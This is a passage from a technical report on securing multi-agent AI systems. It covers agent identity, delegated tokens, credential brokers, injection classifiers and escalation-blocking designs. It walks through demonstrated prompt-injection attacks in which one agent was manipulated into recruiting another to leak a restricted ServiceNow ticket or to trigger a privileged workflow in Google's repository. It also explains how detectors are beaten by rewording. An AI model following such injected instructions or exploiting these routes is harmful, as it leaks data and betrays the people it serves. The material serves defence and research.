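| Copying its contents into the user's ticket | The administrator's | Yes | No |

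The platform should have refused the record agent's attempt to read the restricted ticket, because the administrator had asked only for a different ticket to be categorised. Refusing the copy would also have protected the data. Checking the administrator's permissions could not have led to either refusal, because the administrator is allowed both to read the restricted ticket and to make the copy.

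Both agents were already running with the administrator's rights, so the record agent added tools to the attack but no new rights. One agent with all the same tools could have done the same damage. Discovery mattered because it let an apparently harmless agent use every tool on its team. In other tests, Costello got agents to assign the administrator role to a malicious user and to email data out of the system.

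The case also shows the limits of the remedy for the salary example, which is to run agents with the permissions of the user who starts them. ServiceNow's agents already worked this way. That is safe when the same person starts the agent and writes its instructions, but here a low-privileged user wrote the instructions and a user with more access started the agents. If the low-privileged user had started them, the agents would have had that user's permissions and could not have read the restricted ticket.

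ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly but said it would make no other changes, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. Costello agreed that the model had no bug, telling The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options." Customers control these settings, but it is poor design for the defaults to carry a risk that customers have to read the documentation to discover, especially when the grouping happens without their noticing.

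AppOmni recommends running powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email, in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action before it happens. It also recommends leaving one override off, which is the default. When the override is on, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools without supervision.

The other change is to put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. The categorising agent would then have had no record agent to recruit, though AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse whatever tools remain on the team. Supervision depends on the administrator noticing that a request to update one ticket contains text from another. AppOmni doesn't report testing either change, or how often its attack succeeded.

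AppOmni also recommends monitoring what agents do, and it sells a product, AgentGuard, that monitors ServiceNow's agents. AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard on 19 November, and Costello's article promotes it. This commercial interest casts little doubt on the demonstration, since ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, but it is a reason for caution about Costello's broader claim that companies that don't examine their settings closely are "likely already at risk". Companies can use supervised tools and separate teams without buying the product.

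Costello also found a flaw in ServiceNow's software that let an attacker impersonate a user, which is the forged-identity route. Particle.news' *ServiceNow Discloses and Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing User Impersonation* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 on a standard scale. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. It also supplied patches for the rest. A company can check for the patch by looking up a version number, but it has to review its own teams and tools to find out whether its agents can recruit each other.

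### A trusted account in Google's repository

Google's Agent Development Kit is software for building AI agents. Its Python version has a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change to the code, called a pull request, and maintainers decide which changes to merge. Lisichkin (2026), of the AI security company Pillar Security, reported in *I'll Just Call You* that an agent open to the public could start automated work reserved for maintainers and other trusted people.

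The public-facing agent sorted new pull requests. Its three tools let it view a pull request, add a label and post a comment. A more powerful agent reviewed code or carried out instructions when someone addressed it in a comment. It started only after an automated check confirmed that the comment came from an account with a trusted role, such as collaborator.

The sorting agent posted its comments through adk-bot, which Google's team had set up as an ordinary user account. The account had the collaborator role, so if text in a stranger's pull request led the sorting agent to write a comment addressed to the powerful agent, the comment would pass the check and the powerful agent would start work. The stranger would not need to forge the comment, because the check identified only the account that posted it, not the person whose instructions had prompted it.

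The check should have blocked a comment by adk-bot from starting the maintainers' workflow. It could have accepted comments only from human maintainers, or the team could have given the bot an identity without the collaborator role.

A review of the sorting agent's permissions might easily have missed the problem, because viewing, labelling and commenting all look harmless. An inventory based on direct calls would also miss the connection between the two agents. The comment was a message between them that travelled through a GitHub page, just as the bank's support agent in the earlier example passes data to a billing agent through a ticket. To find the connection, a reviewer would have to ask which other programs act on the comments.

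Lisichkin then examined what an attacker could do with the powerful agent. The agent's access token allowed changes to issues and pull requests but not to the repository's code. The team had not restricted which commands the agent could run, so an attacker could steal the token and use it to edit a maintainer's comments and post an approving review from GitHub's automation account. Together, the edited comments and the approval could make a malicious change look as though people and software had checked it, although a maintainer would still have to merge it.

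Lisichkin demonstrated the attack in a copy of the setup, using Pillar's own accounts. Another researcher had already got the real sorting agent to post planted text in Google's repository, which was evidence that it was vulnerable too.

A few days after the first report, Lisichkin reported a similar problem in a pair of agents that Google's team had just added. One analysed issues opened by outsiders and posted comments as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account asked it to. The check between them had the same weakness, but the consequences could have been worse because the second agent's environment contained adk-bot's long-lived access token and a key to a Google cloud account. Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether the token allowed someone to add code directly to the main version.

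### How serious was it?

Google accepted the first report on 3 June 2026 and later confirmed that it had strengthened the repository's protections. In July its reward panel gave Pillar an honourable mention but no payment. The panel accepted that an attacker could tamper with a pull request, but a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code, and Google doesn't pay for reports that depend on deceiving a person.

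On the second report, Google said the impact was lower than it appeared because code goes through another internal review before reaching Google's own codebase. The affected workflows were gone from the repository by 2 July, and Google confirmed a fix on 21 July. The panel had not decided on a reward when Lisichkin published the findings on 3 August.

Lisichkin and Google disagree less than the headline suggests. Lisichkin describes a path towards a supply chain compromise, an attack that reaches other companies through software they build on, but also says that Google's human review and other safeguards kept the repository safe. Google's reasoning is strongest for the first report, because malicious code could not have got in unless a maintainer acted. But the attack would have falsified the evidence maintainers review, so their review protects less well than it would against an ordinary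 bad pull request.

Google's argument is weaker for the second report, because internal code review can stop malicious code but not the use of a stolen cloud key. Google confirmed that the key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models. It also said the key belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub, which would have limited the damage.

Whether this was the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system, as Pillar says, depends on how one defines such a case. The vulnerable agents were in production, but Lisichkin did not run the full attack there, and AppOmni had demonstrated the same general idea on a commercial platform nine months earlier.

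### Demonstrations and real attacks

None of the reports on ServiceNow or Google's repository confirms that a real attacker gained privileges through another agent. Costello used accounts created for the test. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* describes the Google case as a proof of concept. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow also had no evidence that anyone had exploited the separate impersonation flaw before the fix.

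Other people had tried prompt injection against Google's repository, however. Lisichkin gave Google a record of their attempts but does not report that any reached the maintainers' workflow.

Incident databases can blur the distinction between demonstrated attacks and attacks that have caused harm. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case as an "incident" rather than a hazard. Its explanation, labeled "AI generated", treats the demonstrated attack paths as harm that has already happened. Anyone who counts the monitor's incidents to estimate how often such attacks occur would therefore include a researcher's demonstration.

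The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, because these attacks can be hard to spot in logs. In the ServiceNow case, an ordinary access log would show an administrator's agents using an administrator's rights. The attack on Google's chatbot platform was almost undetectable in its cloud logs, according to SC Media. AppOmni suggests comparing the task an agent received with the tools that it and its helpers used. A company could start with tasks that should involve only one record and look for any in which an agent opened a second.

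## Identities and delegated credentials for agents

The check on comments in Google's repository identified only an account. A company can include more information in each request by giving every agent its own identity and credentials that name both the agent and the person it works for.

### What shared accounts and borrowed logins hide

Suppose the hospital runs its scheduling, reminder and clinical-data agents under one service account, an account meant for software. The account must have every permission that any of the three needs. The scheduling agent can therefore open patient records directly, and the attacker in McKinsey's scenario no longer has to deceive the clinical-data agent. The records system logs the same account name for every read. If staff find that one agent is compromised, they can't disable its account without stopping the other two.

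An agent that uses a physician's login can do anything the physician can, including ordering drugs, and it gains any permission the physician receives later. Sharing a login also makes monitoring harder. Opening 400 records in an hour would be alarming for a physician but may be normal for an agent, and monitoring software can't apply a sensible limit to either when it records both under one name.

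Like the six national cyber security agencies, OpenAI advises companies to keep agents' identities separate from employees' identities, even when an agent works for one particular user. Many organisations gave the US government similar advice when it asked for comments on agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the many that want agents to have unique, verifiable credentials. Some of these companies sell identity products, but the six agencies also recommend separate identities.

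An agent with its own identity still needs limits on its access. If a hospital gives its scheduling agent a separate account but lets that account read every record, the hospital will have an accurate log of any theft but won't have prevented it.

### The person, the software, the running copy and the task

"Which agent did this?" can have several correct answers, because an agent's identity has several parts. For the hospital, the main ones might look like this:

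| Identity | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Person who started the task | Physician P-318 | Ask what the physician requested |
| Agent software | Scheduling agent, version 4.2 | Find other copies with the same flaw |
| Running copy | The copy started at 10:02 on server 12 | Stop the right program |
| Task | T-5530, move one patient's follow-up appointment | Separate this request from the copy's other work |

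The person who starts a task is usually not the agent's owner. The head of outpatient scheduling owns the scheduling agent and is accountable for it, but may not know about task T-5530. Some tasks are not started by a person. If the reminder agent runs every night on a timer, it acts on its own behalf, and its owner is the only person the hospital can hold responsible.

Companies often log only which software acted, not which running copy of it. If a hospital ran five copies of a scheduling agent and an attacker took over one, the hospital could tell from its logs that "the scheduling agent" had read a record, but not which copy had done so, and it would have to stop all five.

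### How a running agent proves its identity

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using existing standards for agents instead of inventing new ones. It treats an agent as a workload, a running program that needs to identify itself to other programs. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://hospital.example/scheduling-agent`. The format comes from SPIFFE, a widely used system for identifying workloads.

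An identifier is not secret, so any program could claim to be the scheduling agent. The agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a private key only it holds. Before issuing one, a provisioning service checks evidence about the program, such as which server it runs on and whether its software matches the approved version. The credential is short-lived, and the service repeats the checks before renewing it. Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys as agent credentials because they do not identify the agent, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

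The agent can present its credential when it opens an encrypted connection. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys, so the clinical-data agent also proves its identity to the scheduling agent. But many companies route traffic through gateways that end one encrypted connection and start another. The receiving system then gets the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

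In that case, the agent can sign each request. It sends its identity token with a second, short-lived token that it signs with its private key. The second token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. Someone who copies only the identity token can't produce the signature, but anyone who copies the whole signed request might resend it, so the recipient should reject expired tokens and numbers it has already seen.

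These identity checks prove only that the right program is running with the right key. A scheduling agent manipulated by prompt injection could misbehave and still pass every check, because the injection changes the text its model reads but leaves the agent's software untouched.

### One request through the hospital

Suppose the physician asks the scheduling agent to move a patient's follow-up to the first free slot after a blood test. The agent can read the calendar but not test dates, so the hospital has approved it to ask the clinical-data agent for them. The request could then work as follows:

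1. The physician signs in through the hospital's single sign-on with a passkey and approves the access the agent has requested. The authorization server, which issues the hospital's tokens, gives the agent a temporary code. The agent never receives the physician's password or passkey.
2. The scheduling agent proves its own identity and trades the code for a task token. OpenAI uses this name for a token that ties a task to the running agent and the person who started it.
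3. The agent exchanges the task token for a token that only the clinical-data agent accepts.
4. The clinical-data agent exchanges that token for another, which only the records system accepts, and reads the date.

The table shows simplified contents for each credential. The subject is the party whose authority the token represents, the actor is the party using that authority, and the audience is the system that should accept the token. The lifetimes are examples.

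| Credential | Subject | Actor | Audience | Scope | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's runtime credential | Scheduling agent | None | Internal services | None, identity only | 1 hour |
| Task token | Physician P-318 | Scheduling agent | Authorization server | Change appointments, read test dates | 30 minutes |
| Token for the clinical-data agent | Physician P-318 | Scheduling agent | Clinical-data agent | Read test dates | 5 minutes |
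| Token for the records system | Physician P-318 | Clinical-data agent | Records system | Read test dates | 1 minute |

The runtime credential does not give access to patient data by itself. According to OpenAI's guide, proving which program is running does not establish that the program is authorized to perform a task.

The clinical-data agent needs a new token in step 4 because of the audience field. If the agent forwarded the token it had received, the records system should refuse it. Kasselman and colleagues advise that tools never forward an agent's token to the services behind them, because each extra system that handles a token is another place where it could be stolen.

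These tokens would make the attack McKinsey describes harder. A compromised scheduling agent could no longer get records just by claiming that a physician had asked for them. It would need a token with a physician as its subject, which the authorization server issues only after a physician has signed in and approved the access. The tokens don't provide this protection if the clinical-data agent can also read records with its own standing permission, because it could then still act as a confused deputy.

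The attacker could also wait for a real physician to start a task. "Read test dates" covers every patient whose test dates that physician may see, so a compromised agent could look up other patients until the task token expired. A transaction token would narrow that access. In the design that Kasselman and colleagues describe, a service trades the token it received for one that covers a single transaction and includes its details, such as the amount of a payment. When the records system passes a request between its own components, it could use a transaction token that specifies the patient. An attacker who found that token in a crash report could not use it for another patient. But if a manipulated scheduling agent had asked about the wrong patient, the token would specify that patient.

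The bank needs an extra step because its fraud-detection supplier has its own authorization server. The bank's agent first requests a signed grant from the bank's server, then presents it to the supplier's server, which issues a token for the supplier's systems. This works only if the supplier has agreed to trust the bank's server. The bank should avoid putting a customer's real identifier in a token when a pseudonym is enough.

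### Impersonation and delegation

Steps 3 and 4 use a protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the protocol. The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person or program it is working for. It can also send an actor token, which represents the party that will use the new token, and specify the audience and scope it wants. The server checks the request against its policy and returns a new token or an error.

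The protocol supports both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the physician, and the records system can't distinguish the agent from the physician. With delegation, the token identifies the physician as the subject and the agent as the actor. A simplified delegation token for step 4 looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "physician-P-318",
  "aud": "records-system",
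  "scope": "test-dates:read",
  "exp": "10:21:00",
  "act": {
    "sub": "clinical-data-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "scheduling-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field contains the current actor, the clinical-data agent. The field nested inside it contains the previous actor, the scheduling agent. Each additional hop would add a layer, with the oldest actor nested most deeply. An impersonation token would have the same first four fields and no `act`.

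Impersonation is still safer than handing over a password, because the token can have a narrow scope and expire in a minute. But the records system would log the agent's read as the physician's, and it couldn't apply a rule such as "agents may never open psychiatric notes, whoever they work for." Delegation solves both problems, so it is the better choice for nearly all agents. Impersonation may be unavoidable with an old system that supports only human users, in which case the hospital should record the agent's identity when it issues the token.

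A separate field, `may_act`, lists who may act for the subject. If the physician's token lists only the scheduling agent there, the server can refuse an exchange by the reminder agent. But the server has to authenticate the program making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who steals one token may be able to exchange it for others.

Safewhere's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the documentation for a commercial identity product, includes a sample request with both a subject token and an actor token. The product checks `may_act` before it allows the exchange. However, the sample program authenticates itself with a fixed client secret, a kind of long-lived credential that Kasselman and colleagues want agents to avoid. Even with delegation in place, someone who stole an agent's secret could impersonate the agent.

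Systems also differ in where they put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in the `client_id` field and the user in `sub`. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications represent actors inconsistently, and proposes using `client_id` for the registered application and `act` for whoever is exercising the authority. If one registered application runs several agents, `client_id` alone would not show which of them made the request. If the records system ignores `act`, a delegation token works much like an impersonation token, and the hospital loses the distinction between the two.

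### A chain of names is not a limit on authority

In the hospital example, the scope narrows between the task token and the next one because the hospital's policy requires it. The token exchange protocol does not require this. If the clinical-data agent requested "read all records" in step 4 instead of "read test dates", a badly configured server might issue the token after checking only that the physician may read records. The `act` fields would correctly list both agents, but the last agent in the chain would have more authority than the first.

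In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) identifies a gap in existing delegation methods. Nested `act` fields record who took part, but no infrastructure automatically reduces the scope at each hop. A permission check outside the model can calculate that reduction.

The records system can't make up for the missing limit by examining the chain. Jones and colleagues require a system that receives a token to base its access decision on the main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. So the records system may not refuse the read on the ground that a scheduling agent started the chain. The authorization server, however, can apply a rule about the scheduling and clinical-data agents in step 4, before it issues the new token, because the token that the clinical-data agent submits still lists the scheduling agent as its current actor.

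Requesting access to several systems at once can also widen authority by accident. Under token exchange, the requested scopes apply at all the requested audiences:

rights = scopes × audiences

If an agent needs to write to the calendar and read from the patient records system, it might request the scopes "read" and "write" for both. That gives it four rights when it needs two, and one of the extra two lets it change patient records. Using a separate token for each system avoids this, as do scope names that apply to only one system, such as "test-dates:read".

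Exchanging a token also leaves the original valid unless the hospital has made it single-use. After getting its five-minute token, the scheduling agent still has the 30-minute task token and can exchange it again. The new token's expiry need not depend on the original's, so a careless policy could allow a token that remains valid after the task ends. Revoking the original may not cancel the tokens issued from it, which can make an agent harder to stop.

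### A valid token with a false purpose

A company could add a purpose to its tokens, such as "book a follow-up appointment." The authorization server's signature would prove that the server issued the token with this purpose and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the agent is using the access for that purpose.

Suppose the patient attached a note containing a prompt injection to the appointment, and it leads the scheduling agent to look up another patient's test date. The physician really signed in, both agents' identities are genuine, and the scope allows the read, so only the purpose is false. The ServiceNow attack was similar in that an administrator had started the agents, and a token recording this would have been accurate.

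The purpose should at least come from a source other than the model. In Muruaga's design, whoever starts the session declares its purpose in advance, along with the resources and actions it should involve, and the agent can't alter these. The hospital has to trust the person or program that wrote the declaration. A physician in a hurry might declare something as vague as "manage my appointments," which would rule out very little.

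Someone also has to translate the purpose into scopes. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but they don't specify a method in their draft. If the model does the planning, any text it reads beforehand can influence which scopes it requests. For routine work, the hospital can avoid this by writing a fixed list of scopes for each type of task. The agent could then select "move an appointment" but couldn't add access to medical notes. Unusual tasks without such a list would need a person's approval.

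Kasselman and colleagues require the authorization server to issue a verifiable grant rather than relying only on an approval button in the agent's chat window, because a faulty or compromised agent could falsely report that the user had clicked "yes." The server might send a notification to the physician's phone and issue a token only after the physician approves the request there. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to approvals that become necessary halfway through a task.

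### Keeping credentials away from the model

To look up a test date, a language model must be told that the lookup is available, but it doesn't need the token for it. If the token is in the model's context (the text it generates from), a prompt injection could get the model to copy the token into an email, and the token may also end up in stored conversations and logs. Kasselman and colleagues therefore prohibit giving the model access to any of the agent's credentials.

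A credential broker is a separate program that holds credentials or obtains them when needed, and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the hospital it could work like this:

1. The model proposes an action, such as "read the blood test date for patient 4471."
2. The harness sends the proposal and the task identifier to the broker.
3. The broker checks that the task permits the action and obtains a one-minute token from the authorization server.
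4. The broker adds the token to the request and sends it to the clinical-data agent.
5. The broker removes any credentials from the reply and returns the date to the harness, which passes it to the model.

Some brokers instead give the short-lived token to the harness, which makes the request. This is easier to add to existing software, but it leaves the token on the machine where the agent runs. An agent that can execute commands may be able to read the token from the harness's files or settings, even if the token was never in the model's context. An attacker could have stolen the access token in the Google case this way.

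Project Navi (2026), a small company that responded to a US government consultation, proposes using separate containers for the untrusted agent, a hardened broker, and a privileged program that carries out approved actions. An attacker who controls the agent's container then doesn't automatically get the credentials.

The attacker can still ask the broker to use the credentials. If the broker in the Google example had accepted every request from the agent, it would have posted the misleading review without revealing the token. The attacker would have lost access as soon as the agent stopped, whereas someone with a stolen token can use it elsewhere until it expires. To prevent the review, the broker or the receiving system would have had to refuse the action.

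The broker is also an attractive target, since an attacker who takes it over may gain the authority of every agent that uses it. The hospital could limit the damage by running separate brokers for scheduling and clinical data, and by having each broker request tokens for individual tasks instead of storing permanent keys. If a broker fails, its agents lose access, so the hospital needs a way to keep booking appointments without those agents.

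### Standards and drafts

Companies can already buy or build most of these parts, but the rules for combining them are unfinished. The IETF publishes its completed specifications as numbered RFCs. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit and that is valid for up to six months. When a working group adopts a draft, it agrees to develop it, but adoption does not make the draft a standard.

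| Specification | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Delegated access through tokens | Published and widely deployed |
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Trading one token for another | Published as a Proposed Standard |
| SPIFFE | Identifiers and short-lived credentials for workloads | In wide use, developed outside the IETF |
| WIMSE specifications | Workload identity across different systems | IETF working-group drafts |
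| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | How to combine these standards for agents | Replaced by a working-group draft in September 2026 |
| OAuth Actor Profile | A consistent way to identify the acting agent | Individual draft |

In April 2026, the document list of the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group included separate drafts for architecture, identifiers, credentials and authentication methods. API Evangelist, a site that tracks such standards, reports that the architecture draft has been revised eight times since April 2024 and that none of the group's documents has become an RFC.

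Kasselman and five colleagues from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta wrote the agent draft. The third revision, `draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-03`, appeared in July 2026. By 9 September the WIMSE group had adopted the work, and `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` had replaced the original. A supplier that advertises compliance with the July draft is therefore using an archived document whose requirements may change. The draft is a reasonable guide to where the standards are heading because several large companies back it, but it contains no experiment comparing its design with simpler ones.

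In the United States, NIST is still mostly gathering views and planning. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched a programme on 17 February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, with guidelines to follow. Booth and colleagues outlined a separate project on agent identity that month, for which NIST's cybersecurity centre was considering a demonstration and asking the public what it should cover.

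NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation summarised the responses to its request for comments on agent security. Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents create new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The summary records respondents' views and does not impose requirements on companies. According to the Technology Policy Institute, respondents who addressed identity saw NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

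In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes recommendations for government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The recommendations apply to tokens in general, so they can help a hospital protect the credentials in the example, but they don't cover how to represent a chain of agents. On 27 October, NIST added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) to a blog series on agent identity. The blog series has less standing than NIST's formal guidelines.

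The hospital can use OAuth, token exchange and SPIFFE now, while keeping the agent-specific field names easy to change. Before buying an identity product, it could ask the supplier to run a task through two agents and decode the final token. The token should identify both agents, and its scope should be no wider than that of the token the first agent sent. The hospital could then have the second agent request broader access and check whether the authorization server refuses.

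## Permission checks and guardrails outside the model

The tokens in the hospital example identify the physician and both agents, but a component called the enforcement point still has to decide whether to allow each request. It sits outside the model, for instance in a gateway between the agents and the records system. A manipulated model can still try to open another patient's file, but it will succeed only if the enforcement point allows the request.

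Many guardrails classify text, such as an incoming email or a tool's result, by estimating whether it contains an injected instruction. If a patient attaches a malicious note to an appointment, a classifier examines the note, while an enforcement point examines the request the agent makes after reading it.

### Guardrails that classify text

Published detection rates for these classifiers vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier with 86 million parameters, on 19 bundles of test material. It flagged none of the bundles but did flag all three openly worded jailbreak attempts used as a control. A classifier from Protect AI also missed all 19. But in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the injections on two agent benchmarks and raised almost no false alarms. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender,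 two detectors built for untrusted content that reaches agents, caught more than 70%.

Even these better results are upper bounds, because the injections came from fixed templates and a real attacker can reword a message until it passes. If a detector has a 70% chance of catching each injection, independently of the others, an attacker who sends ten has a 97% chance of getting at least one through.

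False alarms are also hard to predict. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that changing only the format of a text altered the false-alarm rate, and that the rate on ordinary prose did not predict how many of an agent's tasks a detector would block. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own agents' tool outputs. It should also ask whether the detector's makers trained it on the benchmark they cite.

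### Why the text alone is not enough

Better training could improve detection, but Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue in *Conflux* that no check can guarantee security if it uses only the text available to the model and the user's request. Suppose an appointment note says "Cancel the 3 p.m. slot." The writer could be a receptionist, who may cancel appointments, or a patient, who may not. The check receives identical input in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. Allowing the cancellation would let a patient cancel someone else's appointment, while refusing it would block the receptionist. Randomness wouldn't help, because the check would then allow the cancellation equally often in both cases.

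The hospital's systems have to supply the missing information about who wrote the note. Writing "from reception" at the top doesn't help if a patient can type that too.

The argument assumes worst-case behavior by the model. It rules out a guarantee, but a classifier can still reduce the number of attacks that reach the enforcement point. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show that permissions alone aren't enough to complete a task. If a physician may move either of a patient's two appointments, the access rules don't specify which one the physician meant, so the model still has to work that out from the request.

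### Three definitions of escalation

Three designs published in 2026 use different rules to decide which actions an enforcement point refuses, because they define privilege escalation differently.

| Design | An action is an escalation if | The check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent (January) | The user's request did not require it | How trustworthy and sensitive each agent, tool and database is, and how data moved between them |
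| Agentic Principal Chain (August) | It exceeds the delegated scope, completes a forbidden combination or falls outside the declared task | The scope at each delegation and the actions taken so far |
| Conflux (November) | Anyone who influenced it lacks permission for it | Who wrote every input, and what each of them may do |

Muruaga, who designed Agentic Principal Chain, gives no one-line definition, so the entry for that design combines the three kinds of misuse it targets.

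The same action can be an escalation under one definition but not another. Suppose a physician asks the scheduling agent to move an appointment, and the agent also cancels another patient's appointment to make room. The cancellation is an escalation under SEAgent's definition because the request did not require it. It is not an escalation under Conflux's definition if the physician and everyone else whose text the agent read are allowed to cancel appointments.

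Now suppose the physician asks the agent to follow the preference in a patient's note, which says "Friday". Following it requires moving the appointment to Friday, so SEAgent's definition permits the move. Conflux's definition counts the move as an escalation, because the patient influenced it and has no permission to change the calendar.

SEAgent's definition is closest to the everyday idea of an agent going too far. But its developers, Ji and colleagues, acknowledge that which actions are necessary is often unknown in advance, so their software enforces something narrower than that definition.

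### SEAgent and the path to a tool

For each request, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with arrows showing where information passes between them. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. Agents have a label for trustworthiness, and databases have labels for trustworthiness and privacy.

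Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a list of policies. Each policy describes a path and specifies whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. In one example from the paper, a text message contains instructions for the messaging agent to have the settings agent uninstall an app. The graph contains a path from the user through the messaging agent and the settings agent to the uninstall tool. SEAgent blocks the last step because untrusted content led to a sensitive operation.

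Ji and colleagues wrote four policies for their tests of SEAgent. One defends against confused deputies by denying any path from an untrusted agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above "low", however many agents lie between them. Two others block sensitive operations that follow untrusted tool output or database content, and the fourth stops an agent from emailing sensitive personal data. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the action.

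With these policies, no attack succeeded on either of two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Without protection, 39.1% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, and 7% to 80% succeeded on InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack. The policies' success depends partly on how well they fit the tests. For example, the policy against data theft names the email tool, and InjecAgent's data-stealing attacks use email.

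The 0% result is also weak evidence about attacks through another agent. The researchers found no large benchmark for these attacks, so they demonstrated one case, in which a search agent from an outside supplier asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocked the request. When they measured performance on a multi-agent benchmark, they turned off the labels and policies.

SEAgent's published policies would probably not stop the hospital attack that McKinsey describes. The scheduling agent belongs to the hospital, so staff would label it trusted, and the label would not change when an attacker took the agent over. The policy on untrusted tool output covers writing and executing but not reading. SEAgent would therefore allow the clinical-data agent to read the records by default, unless the hospital wrote a policy for that path.

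### Conflux and the people behind an action

Conflux does not need anyone to label an agent as trusted. It records who wrote each piece of information that the agent reads, and anything the agent produces inherits all those authors. When the agent proposes an action a, Conflux collects the set U of everyone who influenced it and applies one rule:

allow a only if U is known and not empty, and every u in U may perform a

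The permissions come from the company's existing access-control system. When the agent reads text from more people, this can only reduce what it may do, because each new author adds a condition.

The table applies the rule to the attack that AppOmni demonstrated on ServiceNow, where an administrator's agents followed instructions in a low-privileged user's ticket.

| Action | Who influenced it | Decision under Conflux's rule |
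|---|---|---|
| Read the low-privileged user's ticket | Administrator | Allow |
| Read the restricted ticket | Administrator and low-privileged user | Refuse, because the user may not read it |
| Copy its contents into the user's ticket | Administrator, low-privileged user and author of the restricted ticket | Refuse unless all three may edit that ticket |
| Save a category in the user's ticket | Administrator and low-privileged user | Refuse unless the user may set categories |

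Conflux handles reads separately from actions with outside effects, and its read check stops the attack at the restricted ticket. If all three people could edit the user's ticket, the rule would allow the copy even though it discloses a secret.

The last row shows a serious drawback. The administrator wanted the category set, but its value depends on text written by someone who isn't allowed to set it. A support desk exists to act on requests from people who can't carry them out themselves, so a strict version of this rule would stop much of its work.

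Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose planning the order of an agent's reads and actions to avoid some of these refusals. For example, a scheduling agent could move one patient's appointment before it opens an unrelated note from another patient. Reordering can't help when the action depends on the note. An administrator could also delegate a specific permission to the user, but the current version of Conflux refuses delegation at runtime.

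Conflux comes with a proof that its rule prevents escalation under five conditions:

- every action passes through the check
- the system records everyone who influenced the action
- the software applies the rule correctly
- the action that runs is the one the software checked, under permissions that are still current
- the set of influencing people is known and not empty

The proof does not cover messages, so it would not prevent the leak at McKinsey's bank. It also does not cover agents that delegate to or collude with each other. The software's tests on AgentDojo included only tasks that read data, so they do not show whether it stops harmful actions with outside effects.

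Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a similar use of provenance on actions with effects. Their monitor records which data went into each file and compares a proposed action with the user's original restriction. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

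Agents using two small open-weight models carried out 52 and 58 forbidden actions in 120 malicious runs each without the monitor's blocking, and 6 and 7 with it. The monitor enforces a different rule from Conflux, so these results are evidence for tracking provenance in general rather than for Conflux.

### Agentic Principal Chain and narrower scopes

In the invoice example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, an orchestrator passed on a task but dropped the user's read-only limit. Agentic Principal Chain (APC) prevents this by having infrastructure outside the model calculate each agent's scope. A scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and the combinations of actions X that it forbids. When an agent receives a task, APC combines the sender's scope with the scope of the receiver's role:

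S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what both scopes contain, and ∪ keeps everything in either. Permissions can therefore only shrink, while prohibitions accumulate.

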